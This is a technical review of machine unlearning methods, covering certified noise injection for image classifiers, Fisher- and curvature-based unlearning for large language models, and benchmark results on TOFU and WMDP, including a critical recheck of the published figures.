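Koloskova and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. They froze it, replaced its last layer with a small three-layer network, and applied training and unlearning only to the new layers. The guarantee covers the whole model because the frozen part was not trained on the data to be deleted. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85% accuracy in nine passes, 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. A version trained with differential privacy never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

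The noise levels listed for the clipped-gradient runs are too low for the stated guarantee. One run on the digit data used C0 = 0.01, C1 = 100, γ = 0.0001 and a single noisy step. The formula gives σ = 0.20, but the paper's appendix lists 0.028. Koloskova and colleagues say they used a more precise calculation than the formula, but this cannot explain the difference, because an exact calculation for one Gaussian step at the listed noise gives ε of about 6.6 rather than 1.

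The listed values match a KL divergence of 1 nat, but the formula requires about 0.02 nats for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The baseline that adds all its noise at once received the full amount of noise for ε = 1, so the table's comparison favours the clipped-gradient method.

Even the weaker noise left very little of the original network. If the divergence between any two starting points is at most 1 nat, the noisy weights carry at most 1 nat of information about which network they came from. In the digit run, the clipped weights had a length of 0.01 and the noise about 1.8. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to useful information that survives from the original training, but 1 nat cannot hold much of it. The recovery probably had another cause, perhaps that the noise happened to give the weights a good scale for new training. Running the same steps from a random network would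 have tested this.

Another objection, from Alkhatib and colleagues, is that closeness in weights is weak evidence of similar behaviour. They mapped the image regions that influenced the answers of a network unlearned with clipped gradients and of a retrained one, and on a deleted image the two maps looked quite different. This objection holds for the plain distance between two weight vectors, but an (ε, δ) certificate for the weights also covers every output. Its reference model is a retrained network that has gone through the same noisy steps, and such a network can differ a lot from an ordinary retrained one.

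### The argument against guarantees for every starting point

In Dolgova and Stich's experiment, the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, fell from 88% to below 20%. The drop came as soon as the noisy steps began, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not reverse it.

Dolgova and Stich show that the proof of Koloskova and colleagues requires a minimum amount of noise per step, however many steps the owner takes. If κC0 is smaller than C1, the minimum is

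σ² ≥ γ(2 − γκ)(2 − κC0/C1)C0C1 × 2q/ε_q,

where ε_q is the permitted Rényi divergence of order q. With stronger weight decay, σ² must exceed γ(2 − γκ)(C1²/κ) × 2q/ε_q. A smaller γ lowers the minimum, but without much weight decay it raises the number of steps in proportion. Dolgova and Stich describe the result as a limit of the proof technique, so a different analysis might certify the same procedure with less noise.

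They also make a more general argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the noise and applies to any procedure with a guarantee for every starting point.

1. The owner fixes the number of steps in advance from ε, δ, the step size and the clipping radii. The number doesn't depend on the weights.
2. The guarantee holds for any two starting networks, since clipping brings both within the same radius. One of them can therefore have random weights.
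3. Suppose that the procedure, starting from the trained network, reaches a target accuracy 95% of the time, and takes far fewer steps than the fastest possible retraining to that standard.
4. By the guarantee, the same procedure starting from random weights misses the target with a probability of at most e^ε × 5%, plus a small allowance of 2δ. At ε = 0.1, this is about 5.5%.
5. Starting from random weights and using only the retain set is a form of retraining. It would be almost as reliable as the original procedure and just as fast, which contradicts the third premise.

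A method with a guarantee this broad therefore cannot be both highly accurate and much faster than the fastest retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards doesn't help, because the owner could apply the same fine-tuning to a randomly initialized model.

Dolgova and Stich acknowledge a gap in their argument. Retraining that succeeds 94.5% of the time could be much faster than retraining that succeeds 95% of the time, in which case there would be no contradiction. They consider this unlikely when ε and δ are small, and describe their conclusion as a structural tension rather than a strict impossibility.

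The conclusion also depends heavily on ε. At ε = 1, the limit on the failure rate from a random start is 13.6%, so the argument still has some force. At ε = 3, the limit reaches 100%, so the random start could fail every time. A procedure with a large ε can avoid the contradiction only because its guarantee is weak.

The argument is also consistent with noisy fine-tuning beating ordinary retraining, as it did in the small-network tests. It implies that when this happens, the same steps starting from a random network should beat ordinary retraining too.

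### Adding noise to one block of weights at a time

The definition of unlearning doesn't require a guarantee for every starting point. It compares only the trained network with a network trained on the retain set, and these two may be much closer together than 2C0. Dolgova and Stich therefore remove the initial clipping and replace C0 with Δ/2, where Δ is an estimate of the distance between the two networks. (This Δ is unrelated to the gradient in certified removal.)

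Their second change is to divide the weight space into k blocks of perpendicular directions, usually chosen at random within each layer. The procedure freezes all but one block, takes T noisy steps in that block, and moves to the next. Every block receives noise because information about the forget set could be anywhere in the weights. After the last block, the owner fine-tunes the whole network without noise.

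The noise in each direction stays the same. Each block gets only 1/k of the total Rényi budget, but its share of the distance and of the gradient length is smaller by a factor of about √k, and the two effects cancel. With four blocks, the noise vector in a single step is half as long as before, but every block has received its full noise by the end. The benefit presumably comes from the intermediate gradient steps, which can adjust later blocks to the noise already in earlier ones.

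The clearest comparison is on handwritten digits, where Dolgova and Stich deleted every 5 from the 4.36-million-weight classifier. Both noisy methods used the same estimate of Δ.

| Method | ε | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 99.8 | 89.3 |
| Noise in all weights | 75 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| Noise in blocks | 75 | 97.5 | 88.1 |
| Noise in all weights | 90 | 38.2 | 34.8 |
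| Noise in blocks | 90 | 98.1 | 88.5 |

Adding noise in blocks prevented most of the lasting loss of accuracy. On ViT-Tiny, accuracy still fell sharply during the noisy steps, to between 34% and 42% at ε = 50 and between 13% and 24% at ε = 30, but it recovered to about 90% and 89%, respectively, after fine-tuning. The number of blocks made little difference to the final accuracy. Using 32 blocks instead of two lengthened the noisy phase from about 1.5 seconds to 25.

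The guarantees in these tests are very weak. With ε = 50, the probabilities of an outcome under the two procedures may differ by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

### Deleting a class from CIFAR-10

In the main comparison with other unlearning methods, Dolgova and Stich deleted class 5 from a ResNet-18. The block-wise method took 0.85 minutes and reached 83.37% test accuracy, while retraining took 46.37 minutes and reached 86.14%. Its accuracy on the retain set was 96.18%, compared with 100% after retraining. Both networks misclassified every deleted image, and a membership attack labelled them all as new.

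Another method in the same table, SalUN, selects weights by their gradients and has no certificate. It scored 95.10% and also misclassified every deleted training image. A network that misclassifies every image of one of ten equally common classes cannot score above 90% on a test set that contains all ten, so the SalUN figure must come from a test set without the deleted class. The figures for retraining and the block-wise method look like scores on all ten classes.

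A fair comparison uses only the nine remaining classes. If the retrained and block-wise networks get every test image of class 5 wrong, dividing their scores by 0.9 gives their accuracy on the other nine.

| Method | Test accuracy as published (%) | Accuracy on nine classes (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 86.14 | 95.7 | 46.37 |
| Noise in blocks | 83.37 | 92.6 | 0.85 |
| SalUN | 95.10 | 95.1 | 2.76 |

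SalUN therefore came within a point of retraining rather than beating it by nine points, and the block-wise method was about three points behind. The paper's appendix gives a slightly better block-wise score for the same class, 84.33%. When each of the ten classes was deleted separately, the block-wise method averaged 83.79% on the full test set and retraining averaged 85.32%.

The appendix also lists a privacy budget of ε = 165,000 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet runs, which is so large that the guarantee is meaningless in practice. The procedure is fast and loses only a few points of accuracy, but the evidence that it forgets comes from the error rate and the membership attack. Those tests are easy to pass when the request covers a whole class, since even hiding the model's output for that class gives 100% error on the forget set.

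The huge ε is largely due to the distance, Δ, that the noise has to hide. The estimate of Δ was 50 for the ResNet-18, trained from random weights, but only 0.25 to 0.5 for the pre-trained ViT-Tiny. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that pre-trained networks are much more stable under small changes in training. To hide a distance of 50 at ε = 1 in a single step, an owner would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 242 to every weight.

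### Estimating the distance from paired runs

Because the noise depends on Δ, the owner needs a value for Δ before unlearning. Dolgova and Stich estimate it by training ten pairs of networks. The networks in each pair share the same starting weights, random seed, data order and training settings, but one trains on all the data while the other trains without a random 10% of the examples, or without one class. Retained examples replace the missing ones so that the batches still line up. The owner measures the distance between the two networks in each pair and takes a cautious value, such as a high quantile of those distances.

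Ten pairs require twenty full trainings. Each takes about 46 minutes for the ResNet-18, so the estimate takes more than 15 hours, whereas handling one deletion request by retraining takes a single training. An owner would have to process about 21 requests before the block-wise method saved time overall. One estimate can serve many requests, but Dolgova and Stich say the owner should repeat it if the type of deletion changes substantially.

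Ten pairs also provide little evidence about rare cases. Even if the owner uses the largest of the ten distances, a new pair drawn in the same way has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. The formal definition allows for this with a failure probability ρ, but the certificate does not cover the cases that fail. Reducing ρ to 0.00001, the usual value of δ, would take about 100,000 pairs by this method. Real deletion requests may also differ from random ones, because one person's unusual data could affect the weights more than a typical group of examples does.

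The original method of Koloskova and colleagues needed no assumption about training. The block-wise method relies on the empirical claim that training with and without the forget set leads to nearby weights. Dolgova and Stich acknowledge this reliance and describe their guarantee as conditional on the chosen Δ.

If the estimate of the distance Δ turns out too low, the owner can keep the same weights and recalculate ε for the larger distance, without repeating the unlearning. For example, if the true distance is twice the estimate, a certificate's ε rises from 50 to about 140. Overestimating Δ is safer, and on ViT-Tiny an overestimate of up to about 30% hardly affected the final accuracy.

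A proven limit on the distance would remove the need for paired runs. Dolgova and Stich point to stability results, such as those of Hardt and colleagues, that give limits for some convex problems and shallow networks, but no general formula covers modern deep networks. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) tries to set the noise separately for each deleted example, so that typical examples need less noise than the worst case requires. Its full guarantee for noisy training covers only ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay. According to the paper, the main obstacle to using the approach in deep networks is that each example's effect on non-linear training is hard to limit.

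## Fisher-based updates in large language models

Adding enough noise to certify forgetting becomes less practical as networks grow. For a language model with seven billion weights, the simplest certified method would add a noise vector with a typical length of about 810,000 at ε = 1, even after shrinking the weight vector to a length of 1. Fisher-based methods for large language models use Fisher information to decide how to change the weights. Most add no noise and offer no certificate.

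*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) introduced K-FADE, which needs only one or a few steps. A language model reads some text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. K-FADE makes the forget-set text less probable while changing the model's predictions on the retain set as little as possible.

### An uphill step with limited side effects

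Let g be the gradient of the forget-set loss and d the change in the weights. A small step raises the forget-set loss by about g'd. It also changes the predictions on the retain set, by a KL divergence of about ½d'Fd, where F is the Fisher information matrix averaged over the retain set. K-FADE maximises the first quantity and holds the second at a fixed budget:

maximise g'd, subject to d'Fd = α².

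At the best d, no small move that respects the budget can raise g'd any further. This happens when Fd is proportional to g, so d is proportional to F⁻¹g. The budget then sets the length:

d = αF⁻¹g / √(g'F⁻¹g).

The predicted divergence is ½α² however long the gradient is, so the same step size has a similar effect from one step to the next. (One formula in the paper has a stray minus sign, which would lower the forget-set loss, but the algorithm has the step right.)

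A common alternative, gradient difference, uses ordinary training steps to raise the loss on forget-set examples and lower it on retained ones. Each step uses only a small batch of retained text, and the model's owner has to balance the two losses. K-FADE instead summarises the whole retain set in the Fisher matrix F and uses a single update direction for both forgetting and retention.

### Suppressing outputs and imitating a retrained model

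McKinney and colleagues pursue two goals that need different tests. The first is to suppress certain outputs while keeping all others close to the original model's. For example, a developer might want a model to stop giving information about biological weapons without knowing which documents taught it. The retain set can then be any text that represents normal use. The second goal, which is the usual one in unlearning, is to produce a model that resembles one trained without the forget set.

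In certified removal, the Newton step adds the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the deleted data's loss to the weights. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix F gives K-FADE's direction. The Newton step is derived to imitate retraining, and this derivation also determines the step's length, whereas K-FADE leaves the step size α free. For a neural network, the derivation relies on a linear approximation and on training having converged, and McKinney and colleagues offer no guarantee about the error.

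Matching a retrained model and suppressing knowledge are goals that differ in how far the weights should move. A model retrained without the forgotten data still gives fluent, plausible answers about it, and some are right by chance. Suppression doesn't aim to reproduce this behavior, so a strongly suppressed model can be a poor imitation of a retrained one.

Suppressing memorised tokens calls for a different loss from imitating retraining. To imitate retraining, K-FADE uses the ordinary loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p, or 0.01 at p = 0.99, so memorised tokens contribute little. McKinney and colleagues found that log((1 − p)/p), whose gradient has size 1 at every p, is more effective for suppression over several steps.

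In their setting, the developer chooses what to remove. They explicitly exclude the case where people withdraw permission to use their data, because forgetting must then take priority over utility.

### Storing curvature in two small matrices

For a model with seven billion weights, F has 49 quintillion entries. K-FADE approximates it with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which ignores interactions between layers.

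A layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to give an output s = Wa. Let b be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s. The gradient for the weight from input j to output i is a_j b_i, so the entry of F for two weights is the average of a product of four numbers, a_j a_l b_i b_k. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are independent, which lets it average them separately:

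E[a_j a_l b_i b_k] ≈ E[a_j a_l] × E[b_i b_k].

The layer then needs only two matrices, A = E[aa'] and S = E[bb']. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S, approximates the layer's part of F and is easy to invert. If X is the layer's gradient, arranged in the same shape as W, the update is proportional to S⁻¹XA⁻¹.

The table shows the storage for a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, or 64 million weights, at four bytes per number.

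| Approximation | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact F for the layer | 4.1 quadrillion | 16 petabytes |
| K-FAC | 272 million | 1.1 GB |
| K-FAC with corrected eigenvalues | 336 million | 1.3 GB |
| Diagonal | 64 million | 0.26 GB |

The eigenvalue correction (EK-FAC) reduces the error caused by K-FAC's independence assumption. K-FAC sets the curvature along each principal direction to the product of one eigenvalue of A and one of S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each product with the average squared gradient along that direction, measured in another pass over the retain set. It is in effect a diagonal approximation along rotated axes, so it still captures many interactions between individual weights.

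Both versions estimate the true Fisher and need damping, so K-FADE inverts F + μI, which amounts to an extra penalty on the distance the weights move. The main experiments used μ = 10⁻⁸ for imitating retraining and 10⁻¹⁴ for suppression.

K-FADE changes only two matrices in each feed-forward block, the one that expands the layer's signals and the one that shrinks them. In Mistral-7B, these matrices hold 52% of the weights.

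### Forgetting 20 fictitious authors

TOFU is a benchmark that tests how closely unlearning methods imitate retraining. It contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors whom GPT-4 invented. Experimenters fine-tune a model on the full set, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Producing the retrained model for comparison takes little compute, since it needs only fine-tuning on the remaining authors.

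McKinney and colleagues ran K-FADE on Llama-2-7B with a single K-FAC step. These are their results for removing 10% of the authors. SimNPO is a version of gradient ascent with a bounded loss. Text overlap (ROUGE) measures how much of the reference answer appears, in order, in the model's answer.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Text overlap, retained authors | Text overlap, deleted authors |
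|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

K-FADE has by far the best forget quality of the four unlearning methods, and its utility is only 0.04 below the retrained model's. Both measures need some care to interpret.

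Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the distribution of truth ratios in the altered model with that in the retrained model. The truth ratio for each deleted question is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of the right one. A p-value of 0.85 means that the test detected no difference between the two distributions, not that the model has forgotten 85% of the data.

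The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With the 400 questions about the deleted authors, a p-value of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of about four percentage points and 0.02 to about 11. So K-FADE's gap is smaller than SimNPO's, but the gaps differ less than the p-values suggest. With only 40 questions, as in the 1% task, a gap of 11 points would give a p-value above 0.9, so that task is much easier to pass.

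*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives 0.05 as the usual threshold for success on forget quality. Differences between scores well above that threshold mean little. On the 5% task, K-FADE scored 0.87 and SimNPO 0.63, and neither score is evidence of a difference from the retrained model. The paper also notes that forget quality rises to a peak and then falls if unlearning continues, because the deleted answers become less probable than in the retrained model.

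An owner therefore needs to know when to stop. McKinney and colleagues tried a range of step sizes and reported the run with the largest product of forget quality and utility. They chose the other methods' runs the same way, so the comparison is fair. But an owner without a retrained model could not calculate forget quality and would have to choose the step size another way.

Utility understates K-FADE's loss on the retained authors, where its text overlap was 0.52, against 0.98 for the retrained model. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which cover the retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. Lowering that one overlap score from 0.98 to 0.52 would reduce the retrained model's utility only from 0.61 to about 0.57, because several of its other scores must already be low. K-FADE's losses on real authors and world facts were small, with overlaps of 0.90 and 0.86, compared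 with 0.92 and 0.90 for the retrained model.

The answers about deleted authors were also less natural than the scores suggest. In the 5% task, one question asked what genre the invented author Hina Ameen writes in. The original model correctly answered geology, and the retrained model gave a wrong but fluent answer, horror. K-FADE's model repeated fragments of the author's name. The truth ratio cannot detect this because it scores prepared answers instead of the text the model writes. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge a significant loss of fluency on the forget set.

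### How much a diagonal misses

McKinney and colleagues compared several approximations of F on the 10% task with a smaller model, Phi-1.5. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both were much better than a diagonal approximation. The diagonal eventually reached a high forget quality, but only after much larger changes to the retain-set outputs and a significant loss of utility. Including the forget set when calculating F generally made the side effects worse.

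Using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix can change the direction of the step. Suppose two weights affect the retain-set outputs only through their sum, and the forget-set gradient is (1, 0). With light damping, the full matrix gives a step in almost exactly the direction (1, −1), which hardly changes the sum. The diagonal gives a step in the direction (1, 0), which changes every retained output.

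Better curvature estimates take time to calculate. On this task, fitting EK-FAC to the whole retain set took about as long as retraining the model on the benchmark's data. Using K-FAC or fitting EK-FAC to fewer examples was faster and reduced quality only slightly. With 900 examples, EK-FAC took about as long as SimNPO. A model's owner can also store the matrix and reuse it for later requests or other step sizes. Compared with retraining, the time saved should be much larger when the data to be forgotten comes from pre-training, but TOFU does not test that.

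Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SOUL*, an earlier paper, that a single Newton-like step is too inaccurate for a language model, so they take many small ones. Their optimiser divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the diagonal curvature, and caps the change in each weight. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. K-FADE's result with one step suggests that single steps were inaccurate partly because the curvature was poorly estimated.

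SOUL works with different losses, including gradient difference and negative preference optimisation (NPO), from which SimNPO derives. Jia and colleagues tested SOUL on the 10% task with Llama-2-7B. The last column gives the AUC of a membership attack, where 0.5 means random guessing.

| Loss | Optimiser | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 85.3 | 85.8 | 0.79 |
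| Gradient difference | Ordinary | 72.8 | 76.5 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | SOUL | 10.3 | 72.3 | 0.22 |
| NPO | Ordinary | 16.0 | 80.8 | 0.31 |
| NPO | SOUL | 16.0 | 81.3 | 0.23 |

With gradient difference, SOUL suppressed far more of the deleted answers but lowered retain-set accuracy by about four points. It made little difference with NPO, whose loss already worked well.

These results are evidence of suppression, not of resemblance to a retrained model. Jia and colleagues count a lower AUC as better, but 0.22 means that the deleted text looked much less like training data than new text did, a sign of the Streisand effect. Their "forget quality" also differs from TOFU's. It is 1 minus a p-value that compares the forget set with the retain set within the altered model, so any large difference between the two gives a high score. SOUL with gradient difference scored 1.00 on this measure,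 but 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ when McKinney and colleagues retested it with TOFU's definition. Its utility of 0.58 was slightly higher than K-FADE's, but its text overlap for the deleted authors was only 0.02, against 0.41 for the retrained model.

### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

The WMDP benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests suppression with multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Researchers have no retrained model for comparison, because nobody knows exactly which training documents taught the model the answers.

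McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to Zephyr-7B, taking four steps on biology papers and four on cybersecurity texts. They changed only layers 3 to 6 and recalculated F at each step. They compared K-FADE with two published methods, RMU and ELM, which use neither Fisher information nor curvature. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set, and ELM trains the model to give harmless, coherent responses. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade answers out of ten. The last column is the average KL divergence from the original model per token, over answers to 30,000 everyday instructions.

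| Model | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The three methods suppressed the hazardous answers about equally well. K-FADE and RMU scored within the margin of error of each other on MMLU. K-FADE's clearest advantage is its KL divergence on everyday instructions, which was a little over half of RMU's even though K-FADE's retain set did not include those instructions.

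A low average divergence can hide serious damage to a few answers. When a user asked how a virus enters a host cell, K-FADE's model produced gibberish, with a divergence of almost 18 nats. A school biology student would therefore notice K-FADE's side effects far more than the average suggests. RMU's model failed in the same way on summaries about smallpox and Ebola. ELM caused fewer extreme failures, but it slightly changed the outputs on nearly all prompts, and its model lost much of its ability to program.

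Of the methods in these tests, RMU is also the closest to noise injection. Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, describe it as redirecting selected activations towards random targets. Compared with the original model, it lowered the MMLU score by 0.9 points and the MT-Bench score by about half a point. As with Fisher-guided noise injection, training shapes the result, so no information bound applies. These small drops are therefore weak evidence of how noise strong enough to hide the deleted data would affect a language model.

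### Further training brings the knowledge back

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered models for 200 steps, using eight texts per step, which restored nearly all the suppressed biology performance. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to return the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. The K-FADE model resisted this better, but it recovered after training on harmless papers about virology and biology.

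The relearn time is very short, and anyone who can download the weights can retrain the model in the same way. McKinney and colleagues say K-FADE is not an effective defence for openly released models.

A company that keeps control of its model has another option. It can store the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, and add it again whenever the model has had further training:

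new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

This repair restored much of the suppression, even after fine-tuning on part of the forget set. It worked much better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's. It takes almost no compute because it requires only an addition, so a company could apply it after each customer's fine-tuning job.

### Fisher values as a starting point for adapters

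Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains two narrow matrices, B and A (not the A in K-FAC), whose product it adds to W. For the layer with 64 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 320,000 weights.

In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) found that models with ordinary adapters forget slowly and lose general ability. Their method, FILA, uses Fisher information to initialize the adapter. It divides each weight's empirical Fisher value on the forget set by its value on the retain set, much as DeepClean does for image classifiers. It then sets BA to a low-rank approximation of W that is most accurate where these ratios are high, and subtracts BA from the frozen weights so that the model's outputs are initially unchanged. To keep the calculation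 fast, FILA gives all the weights in a row the same importance.

Cha and colleagues combine FILA with a new loss, the inverted hinge:

1 + (probability of the true token) − (highest probability of any other token).

Reducing this loss raises the runner-up token's probability instead of pushing the true token's probability down without limit. They made GPT-Neo models forget 32 passages from their pre-training data, and stopped when the models reproduced the passages less well than text they had never seen. These results are for the model with 2.7 billion weights. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

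| Weights trained | Loss | Fisher start | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 10.4 | 52.3 | – |
| All | Inverted hinge | No | 10.7 | 51.8 | 6.6 |
| Adapter | Gradient difference | No | 61.1 | 45.9 | 14.0 |
| Adapter | Gradient difference | Yes | 68.7 | 44.8 | 6.8 |
| Adapter | Inverted hinge | No | 22.2 | 49.6 | 17.8 |
| Adapter | Inverted hinge | Yes | 16.0 | 49.6 | 10.3 |

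Fisher-based initialization mainly made forgetting faster. With gradient difference, it also damaged the model faster, and perplexity rose from 61.1 to 68.7. The new loss accounts for most of the improvement. Training all the weights with that loss, without Fisher information, preserved the model best.

*Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces VILA, a successor to FILA. According to *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026), VILA corrects FILA's use of the average squared gradient as a measure of variance, which is accurate only if the average gradient is zero. For example, if two examples have gradients of 3 and 5, the average square is 17 but the variance is 1.

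The correction did not reliably help when Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, using Llama-2-7B and the inverted hinge loss. They required every model to keep at least 95% of the original model's utility. Forget quality is given as a base-10 logarithm, so the usual threshold of 0.05 is −1.3.

| Adapter start | 1% of authors | 5% of authors | 10% of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.9 | −14.3 | −16.6 |
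| FILA | −2.2 | −11.2 | −7.5 |
| VILA | −2.5 | −8.2 | −11.1 |
| ReGLU | −0.7 | −5.4 | −1.1 |

FILA's p-value on the 10% task was about 0.00000003, so the test clearly distinguished the altered model from the retrained one. The same paper's method, ReGLU, came much closer to the retrained model. It chooses directions in which a layer's outputs vary a lot on the forget set and little on the retain set, and penalises updates that affect the main directions of the retained outputs.

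Xiao and colleagues attribute FILA's weakness to superposition, the tendency of a single weight to help represent many concepts. Comparing Fisher values weight by weight cannot separate two sets that share weights, as in the two-weight example where SSD and DeepClean failed. K-FAC partly avoids this problem because its matrix A records how a layer's inputs vary together on the retain set. K-FADE can therefore avoid changing combinations of weights that matter to retained text, even if no individual weight belongs to only one set.

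### Subtracting what the forget set taught

In task arithmetic, the owner instead fine-tunes the original pre-trained model on the forget set alone, records the change in every weight (the task vector), and subtracts that vector from the weights of the model trained on all the data. Subtracting the whole vector tends to remove too much, because some of those changes also help the model on the retained data.

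Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, scale each entry of the task vector by

F_f,i / (F_f,i + F_r,i),

where F_f,i and F_r,i are the sensitivities of weight i on the forget set and the retain set. A weight with equal sensitivities gets half the subtraction. If the retain-set gradient is three times as large as the forget-set gradient, it gets a tenth. A second version uses the size of the gradient instead of its square, which would give a quarter.

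Both versions calculate one average gradient for each set. The Fisher version then squares this average, although Fisher information is the average of the squared gradients. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the squared average is 0 but the average square is 1, so the formula can understate how much a weight matters to individual examples.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on TOFU's 10% task with a Llama model of about one billion weights. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs before it can complete the rest from memory. The p-values below are converted from their logarithmic scores.

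| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |
| Subtract the whole task vector | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Subtract half of it | 0.002 | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| Gradient weights | 0.08 | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| Fisher weights | 0.02 | 0.548 | 0.077 | 0.295 |

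Weighting the task vector worked much better than subtracting all of it, but halving the whole vector achieved most of the same gain. The two weighted versions had better forget quality than the halved vector but slightly worse memory of the retained authors. Only the gradient version passed the 0.05 threshold.

The utility score again does not show how the update affected the retained authors. On a model with three billion weights, the Fisher version had a utility of 0.647, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.650, but its extraction strength on the retain set was 0.474, compared with 0.899 for the retrained model.

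On the smaller model, the Fisher version took 7 minutes for the 10% task, compared with 23 minutes for NPO combined with training on the retain set. Calculating the weights from a fifth of the data reduced the Fisher version's time to about 5 minutes, with similar results.

Shah and colleagues apply Fisher weighting to updates from several organisations that cannot share their data. Each organisation trains an adapter and sends it to a central server, along with the diagonal of its empirical Fisher information matrix. The server averages the adapters, giving each organisation more influence over the weights that matter most to it. The server can also limit ½Σ F_r,i d_i² for each retain-set holder. This is K-FADE's quadratic limit on side effects, with a diagonal approximation instead of K-FAC.

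Their main WMDP tests on Zephyr-7B used the averaging without this limit. With biology accuracy reduced to about 43%, the model scored 48.3% on MMLU, compared with 45.9% for an earlier adapter-merging method. K-FADE suppressed much more on the same model and kept 57.2% on MMLU, but it had direct access to both the forget and retain sets.

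## Independent tests of what remains

Researchers who invent an unlearning method usually choose its settings and tests, so results from other researchers are a useful check. Two groups ran Fisher forgetting on small image classifiers in 2022 and 2023, and both found it less effective than its inventors had. Later tests of other methods found traces of deleted data that ordinary tests had missed.

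### Fisher information as a score

Becker and Liebig wanted a measure of forgetting that an owner could calculate without a retrained model. Their efficacy score is

1 / tr(F_f),

where F_f is the empirical Fisher information matrix on the forget set. Its trace is the average squared length of the gradient for a deleted example. They count a lower score as better, because they take large gradients as a sign that the model has become uncertain about those examples. (They also describe the trace as the amount of information that the weights hold about the data, which would make a higher score better.)

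They trained networks with five fully connected layers on 100 images per class, using 20 random starting points for each of two datasets. They then tried to delete between 1% and 100% of one class. The comparison included Amnesiac Unlearning, which subtracts every training update whose batch contained a deleted example. These are the results for handwritten digits.

| Method | Share of class deleted | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
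|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Retraining | 10% | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Retraining | 50% | 100 | 89 | 86 |
| Retraining | 100% | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Amnesiac Unlearning | 50% | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Amnesiac Unlearning | 100% | 13 | 0 | 11 |
| Fisher forgetting | Any | 100 | 100 | 87 |

In Becker and Liebig's tests, Fisher forgetting had almost no effect. Even when the request was to delete a whole class of digits, the altered network still classified every deleted digit correctly. They found the same result at every noise setting they tried, and they blame the published implementation, which clips the Fisher values. In Foster and colleagues' tests a year later, the noise was apparently far too strong, so both results may reflect the strength of the noise more than the method.

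Amnesiac Unlearning ruined the network but improved the efficacy score for every request larger than a single image. A model with one weight shows how this can happen. If the weight is the log-odds of the right answer, and p is that answer's probability, the gradient of log p is 1 − p and the score is 1/(1 − p)². The score is 1,000,000 at p = 0.999, 100 at p = 0.9 and 1.2 at p = 0.1. If retraining would give p = 0.9, the score should be 100, but a ruined model with p = 0.1 gets a much lower score, which counts as better.

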